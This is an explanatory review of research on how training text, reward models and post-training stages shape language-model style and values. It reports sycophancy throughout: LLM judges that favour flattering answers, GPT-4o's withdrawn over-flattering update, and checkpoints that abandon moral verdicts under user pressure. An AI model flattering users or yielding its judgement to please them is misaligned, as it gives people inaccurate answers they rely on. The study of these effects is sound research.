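Developers also use ordinary language models as judges, as Olmo 3's developers did for open-ended chat. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as judges and found that they chose the more sycophantic answer in about 75–85% of pairs. People chose it in about 50% of pairs, and the four reward models chose it less often than people did. Replacing human raters with a language model may therefore strengthen a bias.

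To find out where the reward models' preferences came from, the researchers examined 2,500 comparisons from Skywork, the dataset used to train all four models. Structure and jargon were already more common in the preferred answers than in the rejected ones. Annotators chose the structured answer 65.5% of the time when only one of the two was structured, and the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one contained it.

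If nothing else differed between the answers, these percentages would correspond to reward gaps of 0.64 and 0.18. Even the smaller gap could lead a reward model to score the jargon version higher in every pair, and the test counts only which answer scores higher. A weak preference in the training data can therefore look extreme in the test. Best-of-N sampling also depends only on the ranking, so it would strongly favour jargon among otherwise equal answers. Reward training depends on the size of the gap, and a gap of 0.18 would raise the odds of the jargon version by only about 20% at β = 1.

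Jargon also shows how a reward model can learn the wrong feature. When jargon was the only difference between answers, the human judges liked it less than annotators had in the training data. In ordinary answers, technical terms may accompany real expertise, and a record of which answer won doesn't show whether annotators preferred it for the jargon or the expertise.

The annotators' choices in the training data don't explain the result for vagueness so easily. Vagueness had about the same correlation with human preferences in the training data as in the test, yet the reward models favoured vague answers much more than people did. Across all five features, the average correlation was +0.36 with the models' choices and −0.12 with human choices.

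Changing the comparisons changes the reward model. Bharadwaj and colleagues created new pairs by adding a feature to rejected answers while leaving the preferred answers unchanged, then trained the reward models further on these pairs. Average conflict with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, with reductions of 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon. It rose by 4 to 5 points for structure and sycophancy, which the models hadn't favoured more than people did before the extra training. Overall scores on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, barely changed. The experiment didn't use the corrected reward models to train a language model, so it doesn't show how much the correction would change a language model's outputs.

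### What reward models inherit from pretraining

A reward model also inherits preferences from the language model it is built from. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with ten leading public reward models, six built from Meta's Llama and four from Google's Gemma.

The researchers had each reward model score a list of words as possible answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The words came from a dictionary that psychologists use to measure values in text. Agency words such as "success" and "skills" relate to individual goals, while communion words such as "love" and "friends" relate to other people. The researchers ranked the words by score and compared the median rank of each group. They repeated this for 54 versions of the question, half of which asked for the worst thing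 instead of the best.

The Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed when the models were asked for the worst thing, so they weren't favouring certain words regardless of the question. The effect was medium-sized, with a Cohen's $d$ of 0.40 to 0.43.

Communion words outnumbered agency words among the top ten tokens for both model families, but by a wider margin for Gemma-based models. When the researchers ranked every token that the two vocabularies share, the top ten for Gemma-based models contained an average of five communion words and no agency words. The top ten for Llama-based models contained an average of 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words.

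A second dictionary covered five moral themes. When the question asked for the best thing, Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher than Gemma-based models did, while Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. Only the difference for care clearly reversed when the question asked for the worst thing. A model that ranks authority words higher for both questions may just assign those words a higher probability, so this result is weaker evidence of a difference in values.

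Comparing the ten reward models can't establish a cause on its own, because their developers used different data and methods. Size is another confound, since three of the four Gemma-based models have 27 billion parameters and none of the Llama-based ones has more than 8 billion.

Christian and colleagues therefore examined two of the underlying language models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. They asked the same questions and measured the probabilities of 82 agency and communion nouns as answers. Both the instruction-tuned and pretrained versions showed the same split as the reward models, so the split was present before post-training.

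They also reversed the formula for ideal reward training. If training turns model $\pi_1$ into model $\pi_2$ by multiplying probabilities by $\exp(\beta r)$, then $\log(\pi_2/\pi_1)$ recovers the reward, up to a scale and a constant. They weighted this quantity by the average of the two probabilities to stop words that neither model would use from dominating. For the question about the greatest thing, "Freedom" scores highest under the reward that would turn the instruction-tuned Gemma into the instruction-tuned Llama. "Love" scores second-lowest, and the marker for bold text scores lowest.

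Gemma's tendency to start in bold thus distinguished it from Llama as much as the difference in values did. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models, and the gap generally grew with model size. The calculation doesn't show that an actual reward caused any of these differences, because it works for any two models with suitable probabilities, however their developers trained them.

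The strongest evidence comes from reward models that the researchers trained themselves. They started from instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B and used the same comparisons and settings for both. With about 77,000 Skywork comparisons, the gap between the two was widest at the start, narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed roughly constant. Scores had risen for some agency words, such as "choice", in the Gemma version and for some communion words, such as "families", in the Llama version.

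The researchers trained more pairs of reward models on 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 and 106,000 comparisons from another collection, Unified Feedback. More data reduced the difference, and they concluded that mitigating it takes roughly 100,000 comparisons or more. The number of comparisons mattered much more than which collection they came from.

There were two exceptions. A reward model built from Qwen2.5 3B favoured communion even more than Gemma's did, and its gap with the other two hadn't closed after 106,000 comparisons. On Skywork, the gap seemed to widen during training. Another group's reward models, also built from Llama and Gemma, still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 comparisons. That group used a method designed to preserve the original model's ability to generate text, which may have preserved its values too.

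These experiments don't show how small the gap can get. Christian and colleagues used LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of all the weights, and this may have limited how much the reward models could change. They also tracked the gap over training with only one question, so it might narrow at a different rate for other questions.

The results also don't identify which text caused the split. Llama and Gemma differ in design as well as training text, so the results show only that a reward model inherits preferences from its base model, not that those preferences came from the training text. Training text is still the most plausible source of a preference between freedom and love, and the experiments by Tice and colleagues show that pretraining text can change a model's choices. To confirm that it did so here, researchers would need to pretrain two otherwise identical models on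 different text, build a reward model from each, and train both on the same comparisons.

### Why text and reward are not independent causes

In the approximation $\Delta \approx \beta\,\Sigma\,w$, the training text largely determined $\Sigma$, which describes how features vary together, and the reward determined $w$. If a reward model inherits some of its preferences, $w$ has two parts:

$$\Delta \approx \beta\,\Sigma\,(w_{\text{comparisons}} + w_{\text{inherited}}).$$

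In the earlier example with formality and balanced conclusions, a reward for formality alone moved the model along (1, 0.6). Suppose the reward model also inherits a preference for balance, with $w_{\text{inherited}} = (0, 0.5)$. The model then moves along (1.3, 1.1). The movement towards balance nearly doubles, from 0.6 to 1.1, although no rater rewarded balance.

Text also affects $w_{\text{comparisons}}$, because raters can only choose between the answers that developers show them. If jargon and expertise usually occur together in those answers, rewarding expertise will also reward jargon. A shift described as "caused by the reward" may therefore still come from training text, acting through the reward model or the answers in the comparisons.

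If researchers change the pretraining text and then build a new reward model from the resulting base model, they also change the reward. This experiment measures the total effect of the text, including its effect through the reward. To measure only the direct effect, they have to use the same reward model for every base model.

Inherited preferences could also help explain why models from different developers shift in similar ways. If developers build reward models from the same few language models, or train them on the same comparisons, the reward models will share some preferences even if the developers hire different raters. This is most plausible for open models, whose developers often use public reward models. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic can build reward models from their own language models, so similar inherited preferences would have to come from overlap in their training text.

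Nobody has measured how much of a reward model's preference for writing style comes from the language model it is built on. In an earlier study of ten reward models, Christian and colleagues attributed 27% of the variance in differences between the models' word rankings to the underlying language model, but the study covered one-word answers rather than essays. A program that checks a mathematical result inherits no such preferences, although training against it can still shift outputs toward any style that correct answers happen to share.

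### Two habits that OpenAI traced to rewards

Developers sometimes publish an explanation after users notice a strange habit in a model. These accounts are useful because they describe natural experiments, in which the developer changed a reward for practical reasons and could compare the model's behaviour before and after.

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made the model excessively flattering. OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In a follow-up post, it explained that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company said the changes weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check" (quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*).

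This fits Shapira and colleagues' conjecture, since they expect the strongest preference for agreement from people rating replies to their own messages. But the update also included memory changes and fresher data, and OpenAI's early assessment was that each of these changes may have contributed in combination with the others. If the fresher data was training text, text and reward changed in the same update. OpenAI would need to train versions with one change each to separate the effects.

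User ratings can also affect a model without serving as a training reward. OpenAI's follow-up says the company tests candidate models on a small number of users before release, and that user ratings are among the measures it looks at. Choosing between candidates this way is a form of best-of-N sampling applied to whole models, so it can favour flattery even if the ratings never change any weights.

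OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a verbal habit in more detail. After the launch of GPT-5.1, ChatGPT's use of "goblin" rose by 175% and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. Many of the mentions were in responses to users who had selected a personality called Nerdy, whose system prompt asked for playful language. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, which is about 78 times as many mentions per response as in ChatGPT's other responses.

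The system prompt alone might have caused this, so OpenAI also examined the rewards used in RL. For each task, it compared outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets examined, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to the outputs that mentioned them.

Comparing answers to the same task controls for the prompt, but not for the rest of the answer. A goblin metaphor probably comes with other playful language, which the reward was designed to favour. A better test would replace the goblin with an ordinary comparison and change nothing else, much as Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to do with jargon. If the score stayed the same, goblins would have become common through their correlation with playfulness rather than because the reward favoured them directly.

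OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet mentions of the creatures increased by nearly the same proportion in samples without it. This is evidence that a habit can spread beyond the prompts on which training rewards it. OpenAI describes a feedback loop in which the model's RL outputs, which contain more goblins, are then used as SFT data. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI found many examples in GPT-5.5's SFT data, so the reward's effect had by then become part of the training text.

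OpenAI didn't report retraining a model without the reward. Mentions of the creatures fell in GPT-5.4 Thinking after the company retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, but this is better evidence about the system prompt than about the reward, because users could no longer select the prompt. In training, OpenAI removed the reward and also filtered out data containing the creature words. Two otherwise identical training runs, each with only one of these changes, would have shown how much the reward and the text each contributed.

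## What changes between a base model and its post-trained version

Outside researchers can rarely repeat a company's training run with one component removed. But many developers publish a base model alongside its post-trained version, and comparing both with human text shows how much of the shift appears before post-training and how much during it.

### Splitting the displacement in two

Suppose people, a base model and its post-trained version all continue the same openings, and let $h$, $b$ and $f$ be the average embeddings of their continuations. Then

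$$f - h = (b - h) + (f - b).$$

The vector from human text to the post-trained model's text is the sum of two vectors, one from human text to the base model's text, $b$, and one from $b$ to the post-trained model's text. This would be true for any point $b$, so it doesn't show what caused either part.

The lengths of the two parts don't determine the length of the whole, because that also depends on the angle $\theta$ between them:

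$$\lVert f-h\rVert^2 = \lVert b-h\rVert^2 + \lVert f-b\rVert^2 + 2\,\lVert b-h\rVert\,\lVert f-b\rVert\cos\theta.$$

To express the human-to-base arrow as a share of the whole, we can measure how far it runs along the total displacement:

$$s = \frac{(b-h)\cdot(f-h)}{\lVert f-h\rVert^2}.$$

The base-to-final share is then $1-s$. The table shows the results for a human-to-base arrow of length 3 and a base-to-final arrow of length 4.

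| Cosine between the arrows | Total length | Human-to-base share | Base-to-final share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 43% | 57% |
| 0 | 5 | 36% | 64% |
| −1 | 1 | −300% | 400% |

With a cosine of 1, post-training pushes the model further in the direction it had already shifted. With a cosine of 0, it adds a different kind of change, and with a cosine of −1, it undoes the base model's shift and overshoots. The shares in the last row are correct but not very useful, so it is better to report the lengths and the angle as well.

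The measured angle is biased if researchers estimate $b$ from only a few outputs. An error in $b$ enters the two arrows with opposite signs, which makes them look more opposed than they are. For example, if the two true arrows and the error all have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, the measured cosine is −0.5 instead of 0. Researchers can remove this bias by using a separate half of the base model's outputs for each arrow.

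Researchers can also draw the human-to-base and base-to-final arrows for each opening and compute the agreement score $R$ separately for each set. If only the base-to-final arrows agree across openings, the consistent part of the shift arose in post-training, even if the human-to-base arrows are longer.

### Why neither arrow isolates a cause

The human-to-base arrow depends on the training text, the prompt, the sampling temperature and how well the model learned its corpus. Chatbots' answers in the corpus may also carry the effects of earlier rewards. The arrow leaves out some effects of the text, which act later, through the reward.

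The difference between a base model and its post-trained version isn't an effect of reward alone, since post-training usually includes supervised fine-tuning (SFT). *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) measures how far a model's repeated choices are from a target distribution, on a scale from 0 (a perfect match) to 1 (no overlap). Post-trained versions were further from the target than their base models in all three families, by 0.15 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.26 for Mistral 7B and 0.34 for Qwen2.5 7B. According to public descriptions, Mistral's developers used SFT without human-feedback RL, yet its gap was larger than Llama's. Imitation can apparently produce a change that people often attribute to rewards.

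Extra training alone doesn't seem to explain the difference between a base model and its instruction-tuned version. When developers continued pretraining a base model on text without instructions, its distance from the target fell slightly, from 0.203 to 0.168, while the instruction-tuned version of the same model scored 0.540. These figures measure how well a model can vary its answers on request, not the direction in which its writing shifts, but any comparison of a base model with its final version leaves the same uncertainty about whether extra training alone caused the difference.

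### Three continuations of the same opening

*Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (Anand, Singh and colleagues, 2026) compares human, base and post-trained text. The study used 500 human texts, 100 each from news articles, scientific abstracts, college essays, short stories and opinion pieces. Base models and their post-trained versions continued the opening of each text at temperature 1. The comparison included only continuations within 20% of the human continuation's length.

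To measure closeness to human writing, they built an index of about 600 billion tokens, nearly all from before 2023. For each word in a continuation, they found the longest passage starting at that word that appears verbatim in the index, then averaged these lengths. The last column of the table shows how much of the total drop occurs between the base and post-trained models.

| Kind of text | Human | Base | Post-trained | Part of the drop after the base model |
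|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific abstracts | 12.22 | 8.82 | 6.25 | 43% |
| News articles | 11.74 | 7.78 | 5.34 | 38% |
| Short stories | 10.27 | 6.76 | 5.16 | 31% |
| Opinion pieces | 6.11 | 5.11 | 4.78 | 25% |
| College essays | 10.73 | 5.70 | 4.87 | 14% |

On this measure, more than half of the drop from human to post-trained text already appears in the base model's output in every genre. But the human scores are probably too high, because the index includes some of the human texts' sources, such as the essay site IvyPanda, and some human continuations may match their own published copies. The drop from base to post-trained text is more informative, since neither model's output was in the index.

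AI-text detectors produce almost the opposite result. Pangram, the most accurate detector in the study, flagged 9.2% of base outputs and 98.5% of post-trained ones. GPTZero flagged 2.9% and 84.5%. But a flag rate measures only the share of texts that pass a threshold, not how far past it they are. Detector companies presumably train their detectors mostly on text from released chatbots, so a low rate for base outputs may mean that these outputs don't resemble chatbot writing, not that they resemble human writing.

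Anand and colleagues also filtered the base models' outputs. They discarded those that repeated endlessly or drifted into nonsense, then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rank the rest. They consider this conservative, presumably because well-formed base text should be harder to tell from post-trained text. But filtering could also exaggerate the gap if detectors treat repetition as a sign of machine writing, because discarding repetitive text would then lower the base model's flag rate. Publishing the rates for unfiltered outputs would show which effect is larger.

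The two versions also received different prompts. Base models usually received the opening under a plain heading such as "The following is a short story." Post-trained models received a request for a text on a stated topic, beginning with the first 50 tokens of the opening, so they saw less of the human writer's style. When both versions received the same raw text, the post-trained version's flag rate was still higher, by 31 percentage points for Qwen2.5 7B, 51 for Llama 3.1 8B and 90 for Gemma 2 9B. The average gap in the main experiment was 89 points, so the prompt may explain much of the difference for Qwen but hardly any for Gemma.

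Even with these problems, this is good evidence that post-training moves several genres towards a recognisable chatbot style. Anand and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't show which part of post-training is responsible.

### The shift inside the model

As a model writes, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Anand and colleagues averaged the activations over many outputs and subtracted the base model's average from the post-trained model's. The result is another displacement, but between internal states instead of finished texts.

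They then tested how much of the detectable style depends on this direction. In seven of 11 post-trained models, it accounted for most of the style that Pangram detects, while random directions accounted for almost none. It accounted for part of the style in Mistral 7B and little of it in Olmo 3, Tülu 3 and the smallest Qwen model. Yet Pangram flagged 96% of Olmo 3's outputs and 99% of Tülu 3's, so their writing had clearly shifted too. In these models, the style may be spread over several directions, or it may depend on one that averaging doesn't find.

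The direction affects the text's fluency and relevance as well as its style. Similar directions can also have different effects in different models. The Allen Institute made Tülu 3 by post-training the same Llama 3.1 base model that Meta used for its chat version. The directions for Meta's model and for Tülu 3 at each stage of its training were very similar in which words they made more probable, with cosines between 0.91 and 0.98. But the direction had a large effect on the style of Meta's model and almost none on that of the finished Tülu 3.

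The researchers also computed a separate direction for each kind of text. The cosine similarities between these directions ranged from about 0.4 to 0.87 in the models shown, so post-training had changed the activations in partly the same way for short stories as for scientific abstracts. The study has no more direct measure of whether the shift is consistent across inputs.

### Familiar text that matches the corpus less

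The lower overlap between post-trained text and the corpus seems to conflict with typicality bias, raters' preference for familiar text. If that preference makes a model write more of what was already probable under its base model, we might expect its outputs to overlap more with the corpus.

The most probable text can be atypical of the corpus. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time. The most probable sequence of 100 flips is all heads, but a typical sequence has about 60. If we raise the probability of every sequence to the power 4 and rescale, heads come up 84% of the time. The new sequences are more probable under the original coin but less like its usual results. Similarly, a model that nearly always picks the most likely phrasing may leave out the unusual details in real documents, and so reproduce fewer long passages from those documents.

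The evidence on overlap is mixed. In *AI as Humanity's Salieri*, Lu, Sclar and colleagues (2024) measured the share of words in a text that don't belong to any phrase found on the web, summed over a range of minimum phrase lengths. This score fell by an average of 30.1% after human-feedback training, meaning that post-trained text was easier to assemble from existing phrases. For human texts, they excluded web pages containing copies of the text being scored. Professional writers and historical figures then scored 66.2% higher than the models, meaning their text had less overlap, whereas human text had the most overlap in the study by Anand and colleagues.

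The two measures treat long matches differently. If a 250-word continuation contains one 50-word passage copied from the index, Anand and colleagues' average rises by about 4, which is more than the gap between base and post-trained text in any genre. Lu and colleagues' measure counts each word at most once for each phrase length. Both results could therefore be right if base models recite more long passages while post-trained models use more short stock phrases. The share of words in matched passages of at least ten words did fall after post-training, for example from 25% to 12% in news articles. This fits the explanation but doesn't confirm that post-trained models use more short stock phrases.

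A more direct test of typicality bias would compare the probability the base model assigns to the post-trained version's outputs with the probability it assigns to its own samples. Overlap with a corpus can't replace this test, because a text can be highly predictable without appearing in any corpus.

### Features that move and features that don't

Studies of grammar also find that base models write more like people than tuned models do. *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025) summarises an earlier study, *Do LLMs write like humans?*, in which models continued 500-word passages of human text. Instruction-tuned models used present participial clauses, such as "highlighting the need for reform", two to five times as often as people. Llama's base models imitated the human text better than their tuned versions.

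Not every feature associated with chatbots increases in post-training. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) compared essays on ten topics by Llama 3.1 8B and its post-trained version. The base model used four em dashes and 28 pieces of markdown formatting in about 8,000 words, while the post-trained version used no em dashes and five pieces of formatting in about 9,000. Four dashes are too few to conclude much from. But van Nuenen found that newer commercial models add dashes to people's stories, so the habit may depend on how the developer trains the model.

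Mahapatra (2026) argues in *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* that post-training doesn't increase the divergence in style. The paper counts 24 features, including headers, semicolons and phrases such as "in conclusion", and divides each feature's frequency in a model's output by its frequency in a human-written corpus. The table gives the average ratio for four pairs of models.

| Model | Base | Post-trained | p-value |
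|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | 8.1 | 104.6 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4.0 | 10.9 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.4 | 10.6 | 0.89 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.9 | 7.0 | 0.46 |

The average distance from human text rose after post-training in three of the four pairs, thirteenfold for OLMo, but none of the differences is statistically significant. A few extreme features dominate these averages (OLMo's tuned version used headers about 2,100 times as often as the corpus), so the test could detect only very large changes. Its result therefore doesn't show that the versions are equally close to human text.

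Before any post-training, "delve into" was 178 times as common in Llama 3.1 8B's output as in the reference corpus. Part of the excess in all four base models may come from the comparison, because the prompts called for explanatory prose while the corpus contains every kind of document. Mahapatra also sampled at temperature 0.7, which favours likely phrases. But a base model that uses the phrase this often was probably also trained on a lot of chatbot text.

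### Words that post-trained models overuse

*Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025) compares how often each word occurs in text from the base model Llama 3.2 3B and from its post-trained version, to find out which words post-training makes more common. Both models continued the first halves of 9,853 medical abstracts from 2020, and each wrote over two million words.

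"Underscore" rose from 4.3 to 124.9 uses per million words after post-training, and "nuanced" from 0.6 to 51.4. The reported 8,342% increase for "nuanced" is imprecise because the base model used the word only once or twice. The post-trained version used 814 words significantly more often than the base model did. It also used all but one of them more often than the real second halves of the abstracts did, so on these words post-training moved the model away from human usage. The method can't find words that the base model already overused just as much.

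The researchers then tested whether people prefer text containing these overused words. They had the post-trained Llama write 500 versions of each of 50 abstracts and removed versions containing well-known examples like "delve". For 30 of the abstracts, they paired the version with the most remaining overused words with a version of similar length that had the fewest. They recruited 400 people from countries in the Global South, where AI companies often hire raters, and excluded nearly half of them, mostly for failing attention checks. In the 4,039 remaining ratings, people chose the version with more overused words 52.4% of the time.

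This preference may not be real. The main test put the probability of a result this large by chance below 1%, but it treated every rating as independent, even though each person rated up to 20 pairs. A second analysis, which allowed for differences between people and between pairs, gave an estimate of 0.524. Juzek and Ward report this as highly significant, but their test compares it with 0 rather than with the 0.5 expected by chance. Their figures imply a standard error of about 0.016, so the estimate is only 1.5 standard errors above 0.5. A difference at least that large would occur by chance about one time in eight.

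Even if the preference is real, it is small compared with the change in word use. A choice rate of 52.4% corresponds to a reward gap of 0.096. If the whole gap came from the word "underscore", ideal reward training at β = 10 would multiply the odds of using it by 2.6. Its observed frequency rose by a factor of 29, which would require a β of about 35. Real raters may have stronger preferences, and a reward model could exaggerate them, but the experiment doesn't show either.

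Juzek and Ward attribute the overuse to human feedback partly because they know of no evidence that instruction tuning contributes to it. But imitating a chatbot's answers during SFT could have the same effect, and their comparison can't separate the two causes.

People also seemed to dislike the word "nuanced". They chose the richer version in only 46.6% of ratings when it contained that word, compared with 54.5% for the other pairs. This pattern was noticed only after the data had been collected, so it needs a separate test.

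### Geopolitical preferences

In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) compared the base and post-trained versions of seven models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, each from a different developer. They wrote short scenarios about conflicts between two countries, such as one shooting down a military aircraft that had entered its airspace, and filled in the names from 28 pairs of countries. The models chose which country had acted more justifiably and, in a separate question, which had acted less justifiably. Bladon and Bent asked in English, French and Chinese, swapped the order of the countries, and kept the 31 scenarios on which the answers to the two questions were usually consistent.

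The table shows how much each model's log-odds of favouring China changed between its base and post-trained versions when prompted in English. A positive number means a shift towards China.

| Developer's country | Model | Change after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| China | Qwen 2.5 | +3.06 |
| China | GLM 4 | +1.36 |
| China | Baichuan 2 | +0.42 |
| China | Yi 1.5 | −0.25 |
| United States and France | Llama 3, Gemma 4 and Mistral | −0.72 to −2.04 |

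Six of the seven models moved towards their developer's side, and Yi was the exception. If each model were equally likely to move either way, a split at least this uneven would occur one time in eight. A test that also uses the size of the changes gives a probability of 3.2%. Qwen is the clearest case. It moved from roughly neutral to odds of about 18 to 1 in favour of China, and was the only Chinese model that clearly favoured China after post-training.

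Qwen's preference for China was much weaker when it explained its reasoning before choosing. Its choices then split almost evenly between China and the other country, and the log-odds at the moment of choosing fell from 2.91 to 0.84. Mistral favoured other countries over France when prompted in English but favoured France when prompted in French. Across all the models, Chinese prompts had no clear effect on the post-trained versions beyond their effect on the base models.

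A base model that answers neutrally may still have learned a preference that the question doesn't bring out. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, found a similar gap between what models represent and how they answer, using true and false statements, some of them negated. Simple classifiers could tell almost perfectly from every tested model's activations whether a statement was true. Several base models' answers didn't use this information, and post-training corrected them. Bladon and Bent acknowledge that post-training might similarly reveal an existing geopolitical preference instead of creating one, though they consider this less likely for Qwen.

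The paper's title attributes the preference to humans instead of data, but the study doesn't separate supervised fine-tuning (SFT) from reward optimisation, as the paper acknowledges. The answers used in SFT are also data, and people or other models could have written the preference into them. The results do show that post-training can move different companies' models in different directions.

### What can confound a comparison with a base model

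A base model may already have been trained on instructions and answers. Suppose web text shifts a model by 2 units, instruction data in mid-training adds 3 in the same direction, and post-training adds 5. In a comparison with the released base model, pretraining and post-training would each appear to cause half of the shift, because the instruction data is counted as part of pretraining. The published GLM 4 base model may be a real example. Its preferences between countries were much stronger than those of the other base models, and post-training weakened them. Bladon and Bent suspect that this model had already seen instruction-style data, and they exclude it from their claim that base models are nearly neutral. Without GLM, five of six models moved towards their developer's side, which is even weaker evidence of a pattern.

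Using an older base model reduces the risk that its training text included other models' outputs. In *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025) included OpenAI's davinci-002 because they couldn't rule this out for newer base models. They compare davinci-002 to steel made before nuclear testing, which is not contaminated by fallout.

Their study also shows why a model's continuation needs to be compared with the same part of a human text. They gave models the first 500 words of each human text and used the rest as the reference. The human texts themselves became less conversational and more informational in their second halves, the same direction in which most of the models shifted. Using whole human texts as the reference would count some of this ordinary drift as an effect of the model.

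Prompt formats are harder to match between base and post-trained models. Milička and colleagues gave base models only the text, but told post-trained models to continue it in the same style for at least five thousand words, because otherwise they tended to summarise or evaluate it. Bladon and Bent normally added a sentence about valid perspectives on both sides to the post-trained models' prompts. When they gave both versions of Qwen and Mistral matching prompts, either all with the sentence or all without it, the gap between base and post-trained versions changed by at most 0.31 log-odds, so the sentence doesn't explain their results for those models.

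No single prompt format is neutral, since a chat prompt can make a base model imitate chatbots and a raw prompt can confuse a post-trained one. Testing both versions with both formats would separate the effects of the prompt from those of the changed weights and show whether the two interact.

When post-training is undisclosed, the arrow from the base model to the final model combines several unknown changes, and no choice of prompt can solve this problem. Bladon and Bent say the obvious next step is to use checkpoints saved between training stages, such as those published for the Olmo models.

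## At which training stage the shift appears

Some developers publish the weights they saved between training stages, so outside researchers can measure a model after SFT, after preference optimisation and after RL. Let $s$ and $d$ be the average embeddings of the continuations that the SFT and DPO checkpoints write. The displacement from human text to the final model's text then splits into four parts instead of two:

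$$f - h = (b-h) + (s-b) + (d-s) + (f-d).$$

If most of the shift lies in $s-b$, it arose before this model was trained on comparisons or rewards, so its own DPO and RL can't be the main cause. Rewards used to train an earlier model may still have shaped the SFT answers.

Comparing two checkpoints shows when a tendency appeared in the outputs, but training may have created it earlier. Suppose mid-training raises the log-odds of a formal answer from −7 to −3, and SFT raises them from −3 to +1. Each stage adds 4 to the log-odds, but the share of formal answers rises from 0.1% to 5% during mid-training and from 5% to 73% during SFT. Someone comparing only the shares would credit SFT with almost the whole change.

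Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) can seem to create a preference that the base model already had but couldn't show because it couldn't yet process the question format. A training stage also usually changes the text, the objective and the amount of training at once, so even when a shift appears during a particular stage, the timing doesn't identify which of these mattered.

### Scoring how far a model yields

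The most detailed stage-by-stage measurements concern sycophancy. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026) tested 741 checkpoints, 504 of them from pretraining. The checkpoints come from 30 lineages, where a lineage is one model's path from the start of pretraining to release.

Each trial starts with a short moral account. In one, the narrator bakes peanuts into cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. The user asks whether this was wrong or acceptable. Huang and Cai wrote the model's first answer, "wrong" in one run and "acceptable" in another, so that every checkpoint started from the same verdict. The user then states an opinion, challenges the answer without giving one ("Are you sure?"), or makes a neutral remark, and asks for a second verdict. Huang and Cai measured the probabilities of the two verdict words for this second answer. They used 240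 moral accounts, plus 240 factual claims at fewer checkpoints.

They call a second verdict that differs from the planted one a flip. Their measure of capitulation is

$$S_{\text{op}} = P(\text{flip} \mid \text{user disagrees}) - P(\text{flip} \mid \text{neutral remark}),$$

averaged over both planted verdicts. Subtracting the neutral case matters because many checkpoints abandon a verdict for no reason. At the end of Olmo 3 7B's first pretraining stage, the model flipped 46% of the time after a neutral remark, which is close to tossing a coin.

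Deference measures how far the second verdict follows the user's opinion, whichever verdict the researchers planted:

$$\delta = \tfrac12\big[P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{user says wrong}) - P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{user says acceptable})\big].$$

The Olmo 3 7B base model scores 0.42 out of a possible 0.5, so switching the user's opinion changes the probability of "wrong" by 84 percentage points on average.

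### When yielding begins

In most lineages, both deference and capitulation are present before post-training, but they begin at different times. K2-Horizon 3.7B already shows both at its first published pretraining checkpoint, with no lasting trend over the next 52 checkpoints. In Apertus v1 8B, capitulation stays between 0.08 and 0.26 throughout pretraining, then rises from 0.10 to 0.27 with supervised fine-tuning.

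Olmo 3 7B changes most abruptly in mid-training, when its developers introduce instruction data. Capitulation rises from 0.24 to 0.59 within 2,000 training steps, and deference from 0.21 to 0.43.

The rise in the capitulation score overstates how much more the model yields to pressure. The published flip rates imply that the model flipped about 70% of the time under a contrary opinion before these steps and 91% after them, while flips after a neutral remark fell from 46% to about 32%. So roughly 0.21 of the 0.35 increase comes from yielding more under pressure, and the other 0.14 from holding a verdict better without it.

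Huang and Cai also tested a version in which the user's opinion came in the first message, before the model had given any verdict. Deference in this version stayed at 0.33 to 0.34 across the same steps, so the model was already following users' opinions before it was trained on the instruction data. The new data seems to have taught it how a two-turn conversation works, and the existing tendency could then affect its second answer. In cases like this, a before-and-after comparison makes a tendency appear to start later than it did.

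Post-training can raise or lower capitulation. Olmo 3 7B has two main post-trained versions: Instruct, which answers directly, and Think, which reasons before answering. Post-training lowered capitulation in Instruct and raised it in Think, each by roughly 0.15 or less. Across 29 lineages, the median absolute change from base to released model was 0.11.

These results weaken the usual explanation that rewarding agreement creates sycophancy, but rewards could still amplify it. Earlier rewards may also have influenced the base models through their instruction data. In addition, the score uses the probabilities of two words instead of written replies, and for some base models it matches those replies less closely than it does later in training.

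### Which questions a model yields on

Two models can yield to a contrary opinion equally often but on different questions. Huang and Cai therefore recorded how much a contrary opinion changed each checkpoint's answer to each of the 240 questions. They call this record an item map and tested how well an earlier checkpoint's map predicts the released model's.

Some questions produce flips even without pressure, which could make two maps look alike for an uninteresting reason. The researchers therefore first predicted the released model's map from the earlier checkpoint's answers without pressure, then added that checkpoint's map and measured how much the remaining error fell:

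$$I = 1 - \frac{\text{error with the map}}{\text{error without the map}}.$$

All errors are squared errors on questions not used to fit the prediction. If the error falls from 100 to 15, $I$ is 0.85. A value of 0 means the earlier map does not reduce the error.

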